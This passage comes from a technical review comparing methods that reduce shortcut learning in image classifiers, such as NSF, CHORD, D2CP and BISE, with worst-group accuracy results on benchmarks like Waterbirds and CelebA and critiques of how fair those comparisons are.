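| Just Train Twice | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| NSF | 70.2% | 81.9% |
| CHORD | 71.4% | 81.6% |
| Group DRO | 74.5% | 78.9% |

These are large gains, but each method also makes many more errors overall. Much of the improvement may not come from finding a shortcut. In Bell and colleagues' comparison, the best method on CheXpert was a class-balanced loss, which gives more weight to the rarer diagnosis and ignores the spurious attribute. It reached 75.1%, although it was selected using group labels.

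Garg and colleagues' latent-group method, which uses no group labels in training, achieved a slightly higher AUROC than Group DRO on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Two studies from 2026 compare methods under conditions closer to medical practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses small datasets with very strong spurious correlations that are also present in the validation data. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds images altered just enough to change the model's decision, was the most consistent. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also led the work that introduced this method, so the comparison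 isn't fully independent. The study doesn't include Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that rebalancing the data and separating disease features from shortcut features together gave the most consistent results on three datasets. In one test, the shortcut was the patient's sex, and the harm from relying on it became clear only when the test data reversed the correlation between sex and disease. Rebalancing by sex requires knowing each patient's sex, so this result doesn't show that an unsupervised method would work.

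### Several biases at once

*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) argues that unsupervised methods based on training dynamics can find one dominant bias but can't separate several. The results on Multi-Color MNIST fit this. When neither background colour matched the digit, EIIL was right 10.9% of the time, better than Learning from Failure but worse than DebiAN. None of the three did much better than random guessing.

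CHORD did better in a test on recordings of actors expressing six emotions. The researchers trained one model without labels for the speakers, then measured its worst-group accuracy with groups based on sex, race, two age divisions, and the combination of sex and race. CHORD averaged 67.0% over these five measures, compared with 59.6% for ordinary training, and it improved all five.

Group DRO was a weak baseline here. The researchers ran it once per attribute without tuning, and even when its training groups matched the test groups, it did worse than ordinary training on three of the five measures. Each group also consists of speakers expressing a single emotion, so low accuracy may partly reflect an emotion that is hard to recognise, whoever is speaking. CHORD was more accurate under several groupings, but the test doesn't show that it identified several separate biases.

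### Sorting samples by their features

NSF applies the distance rule described earlier to the features of an ordinarily trained network to split each class into typical samples and presumed exceptions. It then averages each group and takes the midpoint of the two averages, which should cancel out the spurious attribute. Next, it learns to rescale each feature so that all samples in the class move towards this midpoint, which shrinks the features that differ between the groups. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of samples from both groups.

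When Li and colleagues replaced the two parts with random samples on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.1% to 74.0%. The method takes only seconds once the network's features are available.

However, NSF learns its correction from the validation images, which in Waterbirds are balanced between backgrounds, and it can benefit from this balance without their group labels. The theorem described earlier can apply only if aligned samples outnumber exceptions, which they don't in this validation set. If NSF takes its class averages from these images, as CHORD does, the theorem can't explain its success on Waterbirds. CelebA's validation data aren't artificially balanced in this way, so the 84.3% there is better evidence for the method.

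NSF has no separate amplifier, but it needs the ordinary network to be biased enough to misclassify the examples that don't fit the shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for weaker biases.

### Agreement across feature spaces

CHORD looks for the same kind of division in several feature spaces, because an exception that is hard to see in one may stand out in another. For CelebA, it uses six additional pretrained networks, including CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on images with captions. It uses each network's features to split every class into two parts, then tests each split by shrinking the differences between the parts in the original network's features. It keeps the outliers that move back to their own class and gives more weight to those found with several networks. The final step again trains only a new last layer.

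On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original network alone, 86.8% when all proposed exceptions counted equally, and 89.1% when they were weighted. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when the researchers randomised the divisions from all six additional networks, so the content of those divisions matters. But in another experiment, adding a single random division to the original network's own raised accuracy from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%, so a small gain from one additional network is weak evidence that it contributed useful information.

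CHORD still relies on the original biased network, since it accepts a sample as an exception only if the sample is also an outlier in that network's features. The additional networks therefore can't recover an exception that looks typical in those features. They also add information from large outside datasets, which most competing methods don't have.

When the roles of hair colour and gender in CelebA were swapped, so that models predicted gender, CHORD reached 96.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training. NSF gained only 1.9 points on the swapped task, from a higher baseline of 90.6%. This test is milder than the coloured-digit test that XRM failed, because ordinary training already recognises gender with 98.6% average accuracy.

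### Concepts from a diffusion model

D2CP trains a diffusion model to reconstruct each image from a small set of numbers, called concepts, which ideally correspond to separate visual attributes. It then trains a simple classifier on these concepts, selects the images on which the classifier is most confident, and finds the concepts that influence its predictions most. It treats those concepts as spurious and uses them to give each image a pseudo-label.

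The second stage adds two small sets of trainable parameters to a frozen pretrained network. One set learns to predict the class and the other the pseudo-label. During training, D2CP takes each set's features and removes the directions that the other set's classifier uses. It also applies Group DRO to both.

D2CP still depends on biased models in two places. Its concept classifier has to rely on the spurious attribute, because otherwise D2CP would select the core attribute and train the target model to avoid it. D2CP also uses labels from XRM's twin networks, and those labels contribute much of its accuracy.

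| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| XRM labels only | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| D2CP without XRM labels | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| Complete D2CP | 90.8% | 91.8% |

The pseudo-labels are least reliable for one of CelebA's four groups, which is the blond men if the groups are numbered in the usual way. Only 50.3% of that group's pseudo-labels in the training data were correct, about the same as random guessing between two values. However, the selected concept in the diffusion model does seem to capture gender, because changing it changed the apparent gender of the generated faces and left most other details intact.

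### Subnetworks without the bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* tests whether an ordinary network already contains a less biased one. Its method, BISE (Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction), leaves the weights unchanged and learns which neurons or filters to switch off. The remaining network should classify the training data well, with examples that go against the spurious correlation counted more heavily, and its features should make the spurious attribute hard for an additional classifier to predict.

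That second goal addresses a limitation of worst-group accuracy. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that a network can score well even if its features still contain the spurious attribute, because the last layer may give that attribute little weight. In BISE's own tests on digits with coloured backgrounds, though, almost all the improvement came from the extra weight on exceptions. Accuracy was 91.9% with neither component, 96.0% with the extra weight alone and 96.1% with both.

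The main version of BISE uses true bias labels. The unsupervised version replaces them with the predictions of a second network, which trains for a single epoch on CelebA, so it relies on an amplifier much as Just Train Twice does. This version raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 76.5% to 87.5% while removing about two thirds of the original network. These figures can't be compared with those in the first table, which are worst-group accuracies. The 87.5% is an average over the three best runs, and accuracy was 85.1% without a validation set to choose the subnetwork.

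BISE performs poorly on data with several biases, even when it is given true labels for them. On Multi-Color MNIST, it correctly classified only 7.7% of the images in which neither colour matched the digit. Switching off parts of the network was not enough on its own, and training the remaining weights further raised the accuracy to 13.7%.
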